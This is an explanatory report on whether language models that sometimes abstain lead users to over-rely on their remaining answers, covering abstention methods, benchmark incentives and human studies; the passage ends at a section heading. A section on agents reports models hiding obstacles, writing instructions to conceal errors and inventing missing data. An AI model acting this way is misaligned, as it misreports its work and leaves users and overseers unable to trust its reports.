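# Over-reliance on language models that sometimes decline to answer

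## Abstention, reliance and the worry that links them

Some of the answers a language model generates are false. Developers can reduce these errors by building the system to sometimes withhold an answer, which is called abstention. A system that abstains well makes fewer mistakes than it would if it had to answer every question. It still makes some, so its users have to decide what to do with the answers they get.

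Suppose a man who takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, consults an assistant that sometimes declines to answer. He asks whether a herbal tea affects the drug, and the assistant declines for lack of reliable information. He asks whether an old blood test explains his bruises, and it declines again. Then he asks whether he can take ibuprofen for a sore knee, and the assistant wrongly answers that a normal dose is fine. Ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding in people on warfarin. The man believes the answer, perhaps partly because the earlier refusals lead him to think the assistant would have declined again if it lacked reliable information. Researchers have only recently begun to test whether people reason this way.

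### What counts as abstention

*Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the technical literature, defines abstention as the refusal to answer a query but treats it as a spectrum. A full refusal ("I don't know") is at one end. In a partial answer, the assistant might give the usual dose of ibuprofen but withhold judgement about combining it with warfarin. In a hedged answer, it gives a judgement but expresses uncertainty ("probably fine, but I'm not certain"). In deferral, it passes the question to a person, here a pharmacist, who decides. Ending an answer with "consult your doctor" is not deferral in this sense, since no doctor receives the case.

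Hedged answers are hard to classify. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) uses a second model to sort responses and instructs it to count "I am not sure" as abstention, along with other expressions of high uncertainty and replies that point out a fault in the question. A response that takes the question as written and gives too few caveats counts as an answer. Under this rule, "probably fine, but I'm not certain" may well pass as an abstention, and the benchmark would then record no error. But if the question was whether a tablet is safe, the user may still take it. For the study of over-reliance, it makes more sense to count a false hedged answer as an error that reached the user. Little of the research with human participants helps here, because it has concentrated on full refusals and strongly worded abstentions, as Wen and colleagues note.

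Systems also abstain for different reasons. Wen and colleagues describe the decision as a function *r*(*x*, *y*) of the query *x* and a draft response *y*, where 1 means full abstention, 0 means a full answer, and values in between mean partial abstention. Three scores, each between 0 and 1, feed into it:

- *a*(*x*), how answerable the query is;
- *c*(*x*, *y*), how confident the model is in its response;
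- *h*, how far the query and the response accord with human values such as safety and privacy.

The system abstains completely if any score is 0 and answers if all scores are 1. For other combinations of scores, the designer chooses a rule, often a threshold.

The system abstains for lack of knowledge when *a* or *c* is low, and refuses a harmful request, such as one for instructions to make a poison, when *h* is low. Both responses can look the same to the user ("I can't help with that"). But refusing to give a poison recipe is not evidence of how accurate the system is on drug interactions, and a user who takes the refusal as a sign of care about facts is mistaken. The worry about over-reliance is mainly about abstention for lack of knowledge, but users may not tell the two apart.

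A system's abstention method is the score, rule or training that decides when it abstains. Users see whether the system answers and perhaps a sentence explaining why, but never the method itself. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) distinguish the technical policy from what users are told and experience, and observe that research has focused mostly on the policy.

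### Coverage and remaining errors

Two numbers describe how an abstention method performs on a set of questions. Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers. The remaining error rate, called selective risk in the technical literature, is the share of those answers that are false. In Wen and colleagues' notation, it is one minus "reliable accuracy", and any answer to an unanswerable question counts as false.

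In an invented example, a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. The example compares two ways for the system to withhold 20 answers, one using a score that partly identifies the wrong ones and the other choosing at random.

| System | Answers given | Right | Wrong | Coverage | Remaining error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 100 | 80 | 20 | 100% | 20% |
| Withholds 20 using a useful score | 80 | 68 | 12 | 80% | 15% |
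| Withholds 20 at random | 80 | 64 | 16 | 80% | 20% |

The useful score removes 8 false answers but also 12 true ones. The lottery also lowers the number of false answers, from 20 to 16, but only because the system answers fewer questions. Each remaining answer is exactly as likely to be wrong as before, so users have no reason to trust it more.

Something close to the lottery happens in practice. *DeclineCraft* (2026), a benchmark for systems that look up documents before answering, tested two models that developers had fine-tuned to abstain. On the questions they attempted, the smaller model was right 52.2% of the time, compared with 50.3% for the model it was built from. The larger was right 57.4% of the time, compared with 60.5% for its original. The comparison is slightly unfair to the fine-tuned models, because they were trained to abstain whenever the retrieved documents lacked the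 answer, while the benchmark also gave credit for answers from a model's own knowledge. Even so, users of these two systems would have seen many more abstentions and found the remaining answers about as unreliable as before.

Current systems differ widely in how often they abstain. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight models multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, with the right answer among the options. ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained. The Gemini models abstained in about 6% of responses, the Claude models in 36% to 48.5%, and ChatGPT Astra in 63%. People who switch assistants may therefore carry over expectations about abstention that no longer apply.

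### Trust, reliance and the ways they fail

In ordinary speech, "trust" and "reliance" mean nearly the same thing. Research on automation, which began with autopilots and factory controls long before language models, distinguishes them. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that a person or machine will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is the act of using the machine or adopting its output. Trust guides reliance but does not fully determine it. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on. People also rely on systems for reasons other than trust, such as saving time or reducing their workload, as Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*. Evidence from a questionnaire that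 people trust an abstaining assistant more is therefore not enough to show that they rely on it more.

Over-reliance means accepting a wrong answer, or checking less than the true error rate and the stakes warrant. Ibrahim and colleagues cite the lawyers who filed a court brief containing six non-existent cases that a language model had generated. Those lawyers would have over-relied even if the cases had been real, because they filed them unchecked. Under-reliance is the opposite failure, rejecting a correct answer. Lee and See mention paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their benefit. The older literature calls over-reliance misuse and under-reliance disuse.

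Two further terms, automation bias and complacency, describe how over-reliance comes about. Automation bias is the habit of treating a machine's recommendation as a substitute for looking at the evidence. The man on warfarin shows it if he leaves the leaflet in the ibuprofen packet unread because the assistant has already answered. Complacency is a lapse in monitoring. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, links it to situations where other tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. A busy user who stops reading the assistant's replies closely and misses "but I'm not certain" is complacent in this sense.

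Calibration is the agreement between confidence, stated or felt, and the actual frequency of being right. Someone who feels 85% sure of each answer from the system in the middle row of the table is well calibrated on average. Lee and See add two ideas that matter for abstention. Resolution is how precisely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability in the machine. Specificity is how far that trust attaches to a particular function rather than the whole machine. An assistant's abstention method might work well on history but badly on drug interactions. If watching it abstain raises a user's confidence in all its answers equally, that confidence can be right overall but far too high for answers about drug interactions.

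Measuring reliance is harder than defining it. The simplest measure here is the acceptance rate of false answers, the share of false answers shown to users that they adopt. But if the man already thought ibuprofen was harmless, his agreement with the assistant isn't evidence that he relied on it. Some researchers therefore ask people for an answer before showing them the machine's, then count how often they switch. Ibrahim and colleagues call this measure the switch fraction.

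### Where the worry comes from

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave an early and influential statement of the worry in its discussion of safety risks. It defined overreliance as excessive trust in and dependence on the model, which can lead to unnoticed mistakes and inadequate oversight. It observed that GPT-4 still tended to hedge, and that some of OpenAI's early studies suggested this caution "may inadvertently foster overreliance", as users come to trust the cautious approach. It added that the model did not always admit its limitations accurately, and that users might grow less attentive to its hedges and refusals over time.

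The report does not describe the early studies or give data for any of this, including the number of participants and the size of the effect. The passage is also more than three years old and concerns a model that newer ones have overtaken, so it matters only as the origin of a hypothesis.

This hypothesis combines two mechanisms that affect different answers. People who trust the model's caution would believe its unhedged answers, because they assume it would have hedged a doubtful one. Growing inattention would instead lead people to ignore the hedges the model does give. An experiment could easily find one effect and not the other. OpenAI's countermeasure, described in the same passage, was to make GPT-4 stricter in refusing requests that broke its content policy and more open to requests it could safely fulfil, partly so that users would not disregard its refusals. That might help with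 inattention, but it has no obvious effect on misplaced trust in the answers, and could even increase that trust if people take the refusals seriously.

It is not clear in advance whether abstention should make people rely on a system more or less. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) suggest in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* that occasional refusals may make a system seem prudent and give its other answers more weight, while repeated refusals may make it seem incapable. In their experiment with 599 participants, people did not rate the answers of systems that refused as more accurate than those of a system that never refused.

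Ibrahim and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence about over-reliance on language models in general, which they attribute partly to the lack of valid ways to measure it. They may be right, but poor measurement would hide a small problem just as well as a large one, so the lack of evidence doesn't support the worry.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

The worry combines three claims: models that sometimes decline to answer still make errors when they do answer, users accept those errors more readily, and the increase in acceptance is large enough to matter.

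The best supported part of the worry is that errors remain. Researchers can test for them without users, by running a system on questions whose answers they know. The *DeclineCraft* figures are one source of evidence. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* provides another: it replaced the correct option with another wrong one, so that every choice except abstaining was false, and the abstention rate rose by only about 5 percentage points on average.

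To show that abstention makes people accept false answers more readily, a study must find that they are more likely to believe the same false answer from a system that sometimes abstains than from one that always responds. A general rise in trust is not enough, because some of it may be deserved. In the table, the useful score lowers the error rate from 20% to 15%, so a user can reasonably become slightly more confident. A rise in the acceptance of good advice is not enough either. Wolczynski and colleagues found that abstention raised acceptance among people who considered themselves expert and tended to lower it among others, but all the advice in their experiment was sound, so the results could not show how abstention affects the acceptance of bad advice.

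The size of any increase in reliance also matters, because abstention removes false answers that users would otherwise have believed. If users believe half of the false answers they see, the system that answers everything leaves them with 10 false beliefs per 100 questions. With the useful score, only 12 false answers get through, so users would have to believe more than about 83% of them to end up with more false beliefs than that. With the lottery, 16 get through, and the threshold falls to 62.5%. The worse the abstention method, the smaller the increase in reliance needed to cancel its benefit. These calculations treat every false belief as equally harmful, although one could do more harm to the man on warfarin than to most users.

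## Which false answers get past an abstention method

An abstention method removes a false answer only if the system's check finds something doubtful about the question or the draft. A false answer that looks just like a true one reaches the user.

### From question to answer or abstention

Take the man's question about ibuprofen and warfarin. In a system with an explicit abstention method, it passes through four steps:

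1. The question goes in, and the model drafts an answer ("a normal dose is fine").
2. The system computes a confidence score for the draft, say 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1.
3. It compares the score with a threshold, say 0.7.
4. The score is above the threshold, so the man gets the draft. With a score of 0.6, he would have got an abstention.

Many chatbots have no separate component for this. The model has learned in training to write either an answer or "I don't know". If steps 2 and 3 happen at all, they happen inside the network.

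Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether models use their confidence to decide when to abstain. They gave four models, including GPT-4o and Gemma 3, 1,000 factual questions with four options each, and recorded the probability each model assigned to the option it chose. Then they asked the same questions again with abstention as a fifth option. The models tended to abstain where their earlier confidence had been low, and confidence predicted abstention about ten times as strongly as the other factors tested, such as the question's topic and wording. To check that confidence was the cause, the researchers altered Gemma's internal activity along a direction that separated its confident answers from its unconfident ones. Raising confidence made Gemma abstain less, and lowering it made Gemma abstain more. The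 researchers excluded a fifth model, Llama 3.1, because it abstained on only 4% of questions, so the result may not extend to every model.

The score ranks drafts from most to least doubtful, and the threshold determines how many of them the system withholds. In the invented example of 100 questions, the system with the useful score gave 12 false answers and 68 true ones at a threshold of 0.7. Suppose that 5 of those false answers and 45 of the true ones scored above 0.9. Raising the threshold to 0.9 would then cut the error rate among the answers given from 15% to 10%, but coverage would fall to 50% and the system would withhold 35 true answers instead of 12. A threshold high enough to withhold the last 5 false answers would also withhold many of the 45 true ones.

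Calibrating the confidence score doesn't separate false answers from true ones with the same score. Developers often adjust a score so that about 90% of the answers scored 0.9 are right. A common technique, temperature scaling, divides the model's raw outputs by a constant before turning them into probabilities. As Kumaran and colleagues note, this keeps the answers in the same order of confidence. Calibration helps a developer choose a threshold, but if 5 of the 50 answers scored 0.9 are false, they stay mixed in with the 45 true ones.

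### Where the score comes from

*Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* (2025) covers four families of scores. Black-box scores use only the text the model produces, while white-box scores use the probabilities it computes for each word. Judge scores come from a language model that grades the answer, and ensembles combine several scores.

The easiest black-box score to obtain is the model's own statement of how sure it is. Kumaran and colleagues showed each model its earlier answer and asked it to pick one of ten levels of confidence, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These statements separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the model's internal probabilities did, but in all four models they helped to predict abstention beyond what the probabilities predicted. The decision to abstain therefore partly follows a signal that tracks accuracy less well than the probabilities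 do.

Another approach is to ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness, and see whether the answers agree. Wording is a complication, since "yes, it's safe" and "a normal dose is fine" are the same answer. Semantic entropy deals with this by grouping the samples by meaning and computing

*H* = −Σ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ,

where *p*ₖ is the share of samples in group *k*. If all ten samples mean that ibuprofen is safe, *H* is 0. If five mean that it is safe and five that it isn't, *H* is about 0.69. The system abstains when *H* is high.

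Comparing repeated answers works well when the model makes up a different answer each time. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to reply only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. A system that compared the three replies could have detected the disagreement and abstained.

Developers can also train the model to abstain. One method replaces its wrong or uncertain answers with "I don't know" and fine-tunes it on the result. According to Wen and colleagues, such training improves abstention but can make models decline questions they could have answered, and researchers disagree about whether the ability to abstain carries over to new subjects. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) describes another method, which trains models to reason about their uncertainty instead of rewarding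 them only for being right.

Conformal methods set the threshold, and can do so for any of these scores. The developer runs the system on *n* questions with known answers and picks the lowest threshold at which

(false answers given + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α,

where α is the highest share of false answers the developer will accept. With 499 questions and an α of 5%, the system may give at most 24 false answers. The chance that a new question gets a false answer is then at most 5%, provided that new questions come from the same source as the 499.

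That guarantee limits false answers to 5% of all questions asked, including those the system declines. If the system answers only half of them, as many as 10% of its answers may be false. Other versions of the method directly limit the error rate among the questions it answers. The guarantee is also an average, so a system could meet it with very few errors about history and a great many about drug interactions. And if the score does a poor job of separating true answers from false ones, the system can stay within the limit only by declining most questions.

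### Why grading on accuracy rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues offer a two-part explanation of why models answer when they should abstain. The first part concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Some facts, such as most people's birthdays, follow no pattern a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining, even if the text contains no errors.

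Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" in such cases. The second part of the explanation is that developers tune models to do well on benchmarks, and most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. Guessing therefore can't lower a model's score and might raise it.

Suppose instead that a wrong answer loses *k* points. A model with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) if it answers and 0 if it abstains, so answering gives the higher expected score only if *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). To reward answering only when confidence is above *t*, a benchmark should set the penalty at *t*/(1 − *t*).

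| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence above which answering pays |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

(The paper lists the penalty for 75% as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

Penalizing false answers can reverse the ranking of two models. For example, two models might both know the answers to 60 of 100 questions and have a 25% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If one abstains on those 40, it scores 60. If the other guesses, it can expect to get 10 right and 30 wrong, for a score of 70. If each false answer loses a point, the guesser's score falls to 40, below the abstainer's 60.

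Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model as grader, and its marking guide suggests that an abstention may score lower than a fair answer containing made-up facts. Kalai and colleagues propose adding penalties for wrong answers to the established benchmarks and stating the confidence threshold in each question's instructions, so that a model can adjust to it. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) criticizes benchmarks on similar grounds and adds that training on human feedback rewards confident responses whether or not they are correct.

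The arithmetic is sound, but it isn't clear how much of the guessing in current models it explains. Kalai and colleagues argue from theory and a survey of benchmarks, not from experiments that trained models under different grading. Models also differed widely in how often they abstained on the Arctic questions described earlier, so developers evidently have a lot of choice in how often their models abstain, even though they face much the same benchmarks.

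Better grading would not remove every false answer either. A well-calibrated model that answers only when it is more than 90% confident can still get almost 10% of its answers wrong.

### Errors that the model repeats

Suppose many web pages wrongly claim that ibuprofen is fine with blood thinners, and a model learns this from them. It will assign the claim a high probability, repeat it in every sample and say it is nearly certain. Abstention methods based on internal probability, semantic entropy or stated confidence will therefore all miss the error, and combining them doesn't help, because they fail for the same reason. Kalai and colleagues note that models reproduce errors from their training data, though later training removes some common misconceptions. Users may be least likely to catch the errors that remain, if they have read the same pages.

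A model can also repeat a wrong answer it gave earlier in a conversation. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, collected questions that four open-weight models had answered wrongly from memory. They inserted each wrong answer into the conversation as an earlier assistant reply, then asked the model to answer the question. Without documents to consult, the models other than gpt-oss seldom abstained. When the models did answer, they repeated the old error 84.2% of the time if the earlier reply was hedged and 95.2% of the time if it was confident. Because the models had already got all these questions wrong, the figures don't measure how often models err. But they do suggest that getting the same answer again in the same conversation is very weak evidence that it is correct.

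Giving a model passages that contain the correct answer doesn't always help. With such passages, Nemotron was still 16.1 percentage points less accurate when the conversation included its own confident error than when it didn't, and 32.9 points less accurate when a user insisted on the error. Under the same user pressure, gpt-oss's accuracy dropped 12.6 points, and the correct answers it lost turned into abstentions more often than into the old error. Abstaining withholds an answer that the documents contained, but it doesn't mislead the user as repeating the error does.

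### Questions that have no answer as asked

Confidence scores rate the draft answer, but sometimes the fault is in the question. For example, someone might ask how long warfarin's antibiotic effect lasts, when warfarin is not an antibiotic. Wen and colleagues point out that a model's confidence is a poor measure of whether a question can be answered at all.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) was the first large comparison of how models handle such questions. It tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. The questions fall into six overlapping groups: no known answer, a false premise, an answer that may have changed since the model's training, dependence on personal opinion, a missing necessary fact, and unclear intent. One question asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without giving the dog's weight.

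The main measure was the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. It ranged from nearly all, on a set of questions with no known answer, to almost none, on a set of medical questions. Model size made almost no difference; Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters did about equally well. More accurate models didn't reliably abstain more, and on questions whose answers had changed since training, they tended to abstain less.

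Fine-tuning two models to reason step by step reduced their abstention by 24% on average. The fine-tuned models often invented the missing information, and sometimes gave a definite final answer even though their written reasoning expressed doubt. Letting them reason for longer made them more accurate but generally reduced their abstention further. A carefully written instruction helped, though Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that it addresses the underlying weakness.

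These results are only a starting point for judging current systems. The models tested included GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which newer models have long overtaken. The benchmark also counts hedged replies as abstentions, which has the drawback described earlier. The language model that sorted the replies matched human labels on 88% of a sample.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* that models which did well on solvable problems abstained on only 18.6% to 41.4% of problems that lacked a necessary fact. The lowest figure came from a fairly old open model, so the newest systems may do better.

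The researchers then had a second model read the first model's written reasoning and judge whether it had recognised that something was missing. After ordinary reinforcement learning on problems of this kind, one version of Qwen3 recognised the gap in 77.8% of cases but abstained in only 63.6%. It therefore recognised the gap and answered anyway in at least 14% of cases. In another 22%, it didn't recognise the gap. A user who sees only the final answer can't tell either kind of failure from a sound answer.

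To close the gap, Gu and colleagues trained models to state whether a question is answerable before trying to solve it, and to stop if it isn't. After training, the models abstained nearly every time they noticed missing information. But such a fix can be narrow, because their scoring rule rewards abstaining only when information is missing. On a complete question, a model loses a point for abstaining and nothing for a wrong answer. A model that doesn't know the answer to a complete question therefore does better to guess, and the incentive is even stronger than under plain accuracy grading.

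The results are more complicated when models are given documents. Pagadala and colleagues varied what they gave the four models to read. Below, "on topic" describes passages about the subject that lack the answer, and "closely relevant" describes passages that also lack the answer but come from documents that human annotators had marked as evidence.

| Abstention rate | No passages | On topic, no answer | Closely relevant, no answer | Answer included |
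|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 8.5% | 57.8% | 42.6% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3.5 | 2.0% | 41.8% | 27.9% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss | 29.0% | 31.9% | 21.2% | 2.4% |
| Nemotron | 1.5% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

These rates are for questions that the models had already answered wrong from memory, and most of the conversations also contained the earlier wrong answer. Gemma and Qwen abstained far more often with unhelpful passages than with none, perhaps because they treated the passages as the place to find the answer. All four models abstained less when the passages came closer to the answer without containing it. Some of those passages may have supported a fair inference, but a document that looks like the right source can also lead a model to answer when it should abstain, and it may well reassure the user for the same reason. Nemotron hardly abstained under any condition, so a company that replaced one of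 these models with another could change the remaining errors a great deal, even if it kept the same search system.

### Questions unlike those used to set the threshold

A developer chooses a threshold to suit a particular set of questions. If those were exam questions and the users are worried patients who write in fragments, the same score may correspond to a different chance that the answer is correct, and a conformal guarantee no longer applies. Kalai and colleagues give a simpler example of unfamiliar input. A model may get wrong whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, because its training data rarely include the question in that form.

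A small change in the prompt can change how often a model abstains. The latest version of *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests three small models from 2026 on logic problems whose answer is always "true" or "false". With "Unknown" added as a third option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time and their accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. Replacing "Unknown" with an irrelevant word such as "Cerulean" had nearly the same effect. One model's output described the word as a placeholder for uncertainty. On most sets of ordinary four-option questions, adding "Unknown" changed little.

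The researchers then removed the extra option and retested the models on the problems they had abstained on. The models got about 66% right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Ling and colleagues conclude that models partly imitate the outward form of abstention instead of expressing real uncertainty.

The paper's own figures suggest that the abstentions were still useful. Adding the option to abstain cut false answers from about 21 to about 6 per 100 problems, and the error rate among the answers given fell from about 21% to about 9%. The models withheld about 20 right answers to avoid 15 wrong ones, which is a large loss but far better than withholding answers at random. The more serious problem is that abstention depended heavily on the format, so a developer who measures the error rate with one prompt can't assume that it will hold with another.

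### Agents that leave out what went wrong

An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a search engine or a code editor. An agent's equivalent of "I don't know" is reporting that something stopped the work. Suppose the man asks an agent to check his medicines against a hospital database. The database doesn't load, and the agent writes its summary from memory without mentioning the failure. If every sentence in the summary is true, a test that checks only for false statements won't detect the problem, but the man will still wrongly believe that the agent checked the database.

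OpenAI found a problem of this kind in its November 2026 models. Its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that in two tests the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which documents the safety tests, has a page on "Blocker Deception". The card also describes both models as similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, in a passage quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, so the change was specific rather than a general decline in honesty. Owen (2026), in *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, relays The New Stack's report that Astra was twice as likely to hide coding failures, but cautions that the headline omits what Astra was compared with. Doubling a rate of 1% would matter much less than doubling one of 20%.

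Earlier incidents suggest a possible cause. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol'un hatalarını gizlemek için talimatlar yazdığını açıkladı*, a Turkish news report, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol had been adding instructions to the summaries it wrote for its own later use, including instructions to conceal errors or make up missing records. OpenAI found this behaviour in 2.15% of that model's summaries and 0.27% of GPT-6 Astra's. In a separate incident, a model that couldn't obtain earnings data for part of California invented the figures. OpenAI saw these cases in training and testing, and reported no harm to users. It thinks misleading replies had received higher rewards during training. If so, the incentive resembles the one that Kalai and colleagues describe, except that the model is rewarded for making a task look finished rather than for a lucky guess.

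Developers can influence when an agent stops. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* describes suggested instructions for the model to make reasonable, reversible assumptions, keep working and state what it assumed. The model should stop and ask if it is blocked, the scope of the task changes a lot or the user has to make a decision. This spares the user many interruptions, but it depends on the agent reporting its assumptions and obstacles, which the new models did worse at in OpenAI's two tests. OpenAI says that instructions it added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions.

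An agent can also fail to answer for reasons unrelated to doubt. In the search experiments by Pagadala and colleagues, Nemotron sometimes had the decisive passage from the start and still kept searching until it ran out of attempts. It returned no answer in 19 of 51 such runs. A user might mistake this for caution, although the agent already had what it needed to answer.

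## When fewer false answers lead to less harm, and when they do not

If abstention leads users to accept a larger share of the remaining false answers, harm will fall less than the error rate does, and may even rise.

### The break-even condition

The thresholds in the earlier example of 100 questions, about 83% for the useful score and 62.5% for the lottery, follow from a general condition. Suppose a system that always answers gives *F* false answers to a set of questions, and users accept a share *a*₀ of them. A developer adds an abstention method that removes a share *r* of the false answers, and the acceptance rate changes to *a*₁. Users used to accept *a*₀*F* false answers and now accept *a*₁(1 − *r*)*F*. The second number is larger only if

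*a*₁ > *a*₀ / (1 − *r*).

Since an acceptance rate can't exceed 1, a rise is possible only if *a*₀ is below 1 − *r*.

If the method removes 30% of false answers and users used to accept half of them, the break-even acceptance rate is 0.5/0.7, or about 71%. Above that rate, users would accept more false answers in total than before. If the method removes half of the false answers and users used to accept 60%, the break-even rate is 0.6/0.5, or 120%. Acceptance can't exceed 100%, so the number of accepted false answers must fall, even if users start believing every answer.

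| Acceptance rate before | Break-even if 30% removed | If 50% removed | If 70% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 20% | 33% |
| 30% | 43% | 60% | no rise possible |
| 50% | 71% | no rise possible | no rise possible |
| 60% | 86% | no rise possible | no rise possible |
| 90% | no rise possible | no rise possible | no rise possible |

A reversal is therefore mainly a risk where users previously checked answers carefully. If they accepted only 10% of false answers, a rise of just over 4 percentage points in that rate cancels the benefit of removing 30% of false answers. People who already accepted most false answers have little room to get worse, so for them the more likely result is a smaller benefit than the error rate suggests. If acceptance rises from 50% to 60% and the method removes 30% of false answers, the number accepted falls by 16%.

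Safety calculations sometimes leave out this change in behaviour. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) considers a researcher who spots 80% of hazards, working alongside an AI that spots 60%. If their misses are independent, 8% of hazards are missed by both. With an AI that spots 70%, the figure falls to 6%, but this assumes the researcher still spots 80%. If the better AI made the researcher less attentive, so that they spotted fewer than about 73%, the pair would miss more hazards than before.

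A higher acceptance rate doesn't always mean that people have become more trusting. Suppose users accept 50 of 100 false answers, and the method removes 30 crude mistakes, of which they would have accepted only 5. They still accept the other 45, now out of 70, so the acceptance rate rises from 50% to 64% although nobody has changed their behaviour. A rise of this kind can't go past the break-even, because the total number of false answers accepted goes up only if users accept some that they would have rejected before.

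The condition also applies to harm if *r* is the share of potential harm removed and the acceptance rates weight errors by how harmful they could be. A method that removes many mistakes about history and few about drugs might remove 30% of false answers but only 5% of potential harm. If the earlier acceptance rate was 50%, the break-even rate would be about 53% for harm, compared with 71% for the number of false answers.

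### When checking stops being worthwhile

One reason for people to accept more false answers is that checking takes time. A person who weighs costs and benefits will check an answer if

believed error rate × chance of catching an error × loss from accepting one > cost of checking.

Suppose a user loses 100 units by accepting a false answer and 8 by checking an answer, and a check catches 90% of errors. The user asks 1,000 questions of a system that always answers, then asks the same questions of one that abstains on 150.

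| | Always answers | Sometimes abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Answers given | 1,000 | 850 |
| False answers | 120 (12%) | 51 (6%) |
| Expected gain from checking an answer | 10.8 | 5.4 |
| Cost of checking it | 8 | 8 |
| Does the user check? | Yes | No |
| False answers accepted | 12 | 51 |
| Expected cost per answer | 9.2 | 6 |

The method removes more than half of the false answers, but the user accepts over four times as many false answers as before because they no longer check. The user is still better off, since the loss per answer falls from 9.2 (8 from checking and 1.2 from missed errors) to 6, all from errors. If the user had kept checking, the loss would have been 8.6.

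These numbers are chosen to produce a reversal, which happens only because the error rate falls below about 8.9%, the point where checking stops being worthwhile. If the rate had fallen from 12% to 10%, the user would have kept checking and accepted fewer errors. If it had started at 8%, the user would never have checked, and abstention could only have helped. The same is true if errors are hard to catch, since a check that catches 30% of them gains only 3.6 even at the higher error rate.

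*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) uses a similar rule for a worker who can do a task alone or hand it to an AI. Huang and colleagues add that a worker who catches an error still has to redo the task, which takes effort and may fail, so catching an error is worth less than the loss it avoids. The worker also chooses how thoroughly to check. A worker who already delegates would reduce checking gradually as it becomes less worthwhile, and the sudden change comes when a worker switches from doing the task alone to delegating it. To illustrate the model, they fit it to data from one clinician, who they estimate caught only about 9% of the AI's errors. If that is typical of difficult work, the 90% in the example is very optimistic.

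A user can also work out the answer without the system. According to *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), a person who trusts the AI will accept its answer if

*P*(AI right) ≥ *P*(person right) − effort / (reward for being right + penalty for being wrong).

If the effort is 8 and the reward and penalty add up to 100, someone who would be right 95% of the time accepts answers from any system that is right at least 87% of the time. They may therefore rely on a system they know is less accurate than they are.

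Experiments support parts of this account. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke et al., 2022) reports five studies in which 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. In one study, 114 people solved difficult mazes for a bonus of 1 cent each in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus was higher. Making suggestions easier to check had a similar effect. People accepted fewer wrong ones when the display highlighted the AI's route on the maze than when it listed the route as written directions. The 15 people whose display also marked where the route went through a wall accepted none. These studies varied the reward and the effort of checking, but didn't test what happens when the AI becomes more accurate.

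Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* varied the AI's accuracy. Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge job applicants' mathematical ability from their CVs, with a bonus for accuracy. Some had help from an AI that was right about 85% of the time and others from one that was right about 75% of the time, and they were told which they had. Recruiters with the better AI followed it 74% of the time, compared with 53% for the others. They also spent about 10 seconds less on each CV, which is a large reduction given that recruiters without AI took about 20 seconds per CV.

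The evidence that less effort led to worse decisions is much weaker. Recruiters without AI were right 72.3% of the time. The better AI raised this by 2.1 percentage points and the worse AI by 3.1, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.52). The worse AI had a clearer advantage on a ten-point scale that also accounted for recruiters' confidence (*p* about 0.05). But recruiters with the better AI were right only about 74% of the time, when accepting every recommendation would have made them right about 85% of the time. Most of their mistakes must therefore have come from rejecting good advice rather than accepting bad advice. The experiment, in which neither AI abstained, is good evidence that people put in less effort when they know a system is more accurate, but poor evidence that greater accuracy leads to worse decisions.

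### Sensible and mistaken reductions in checking

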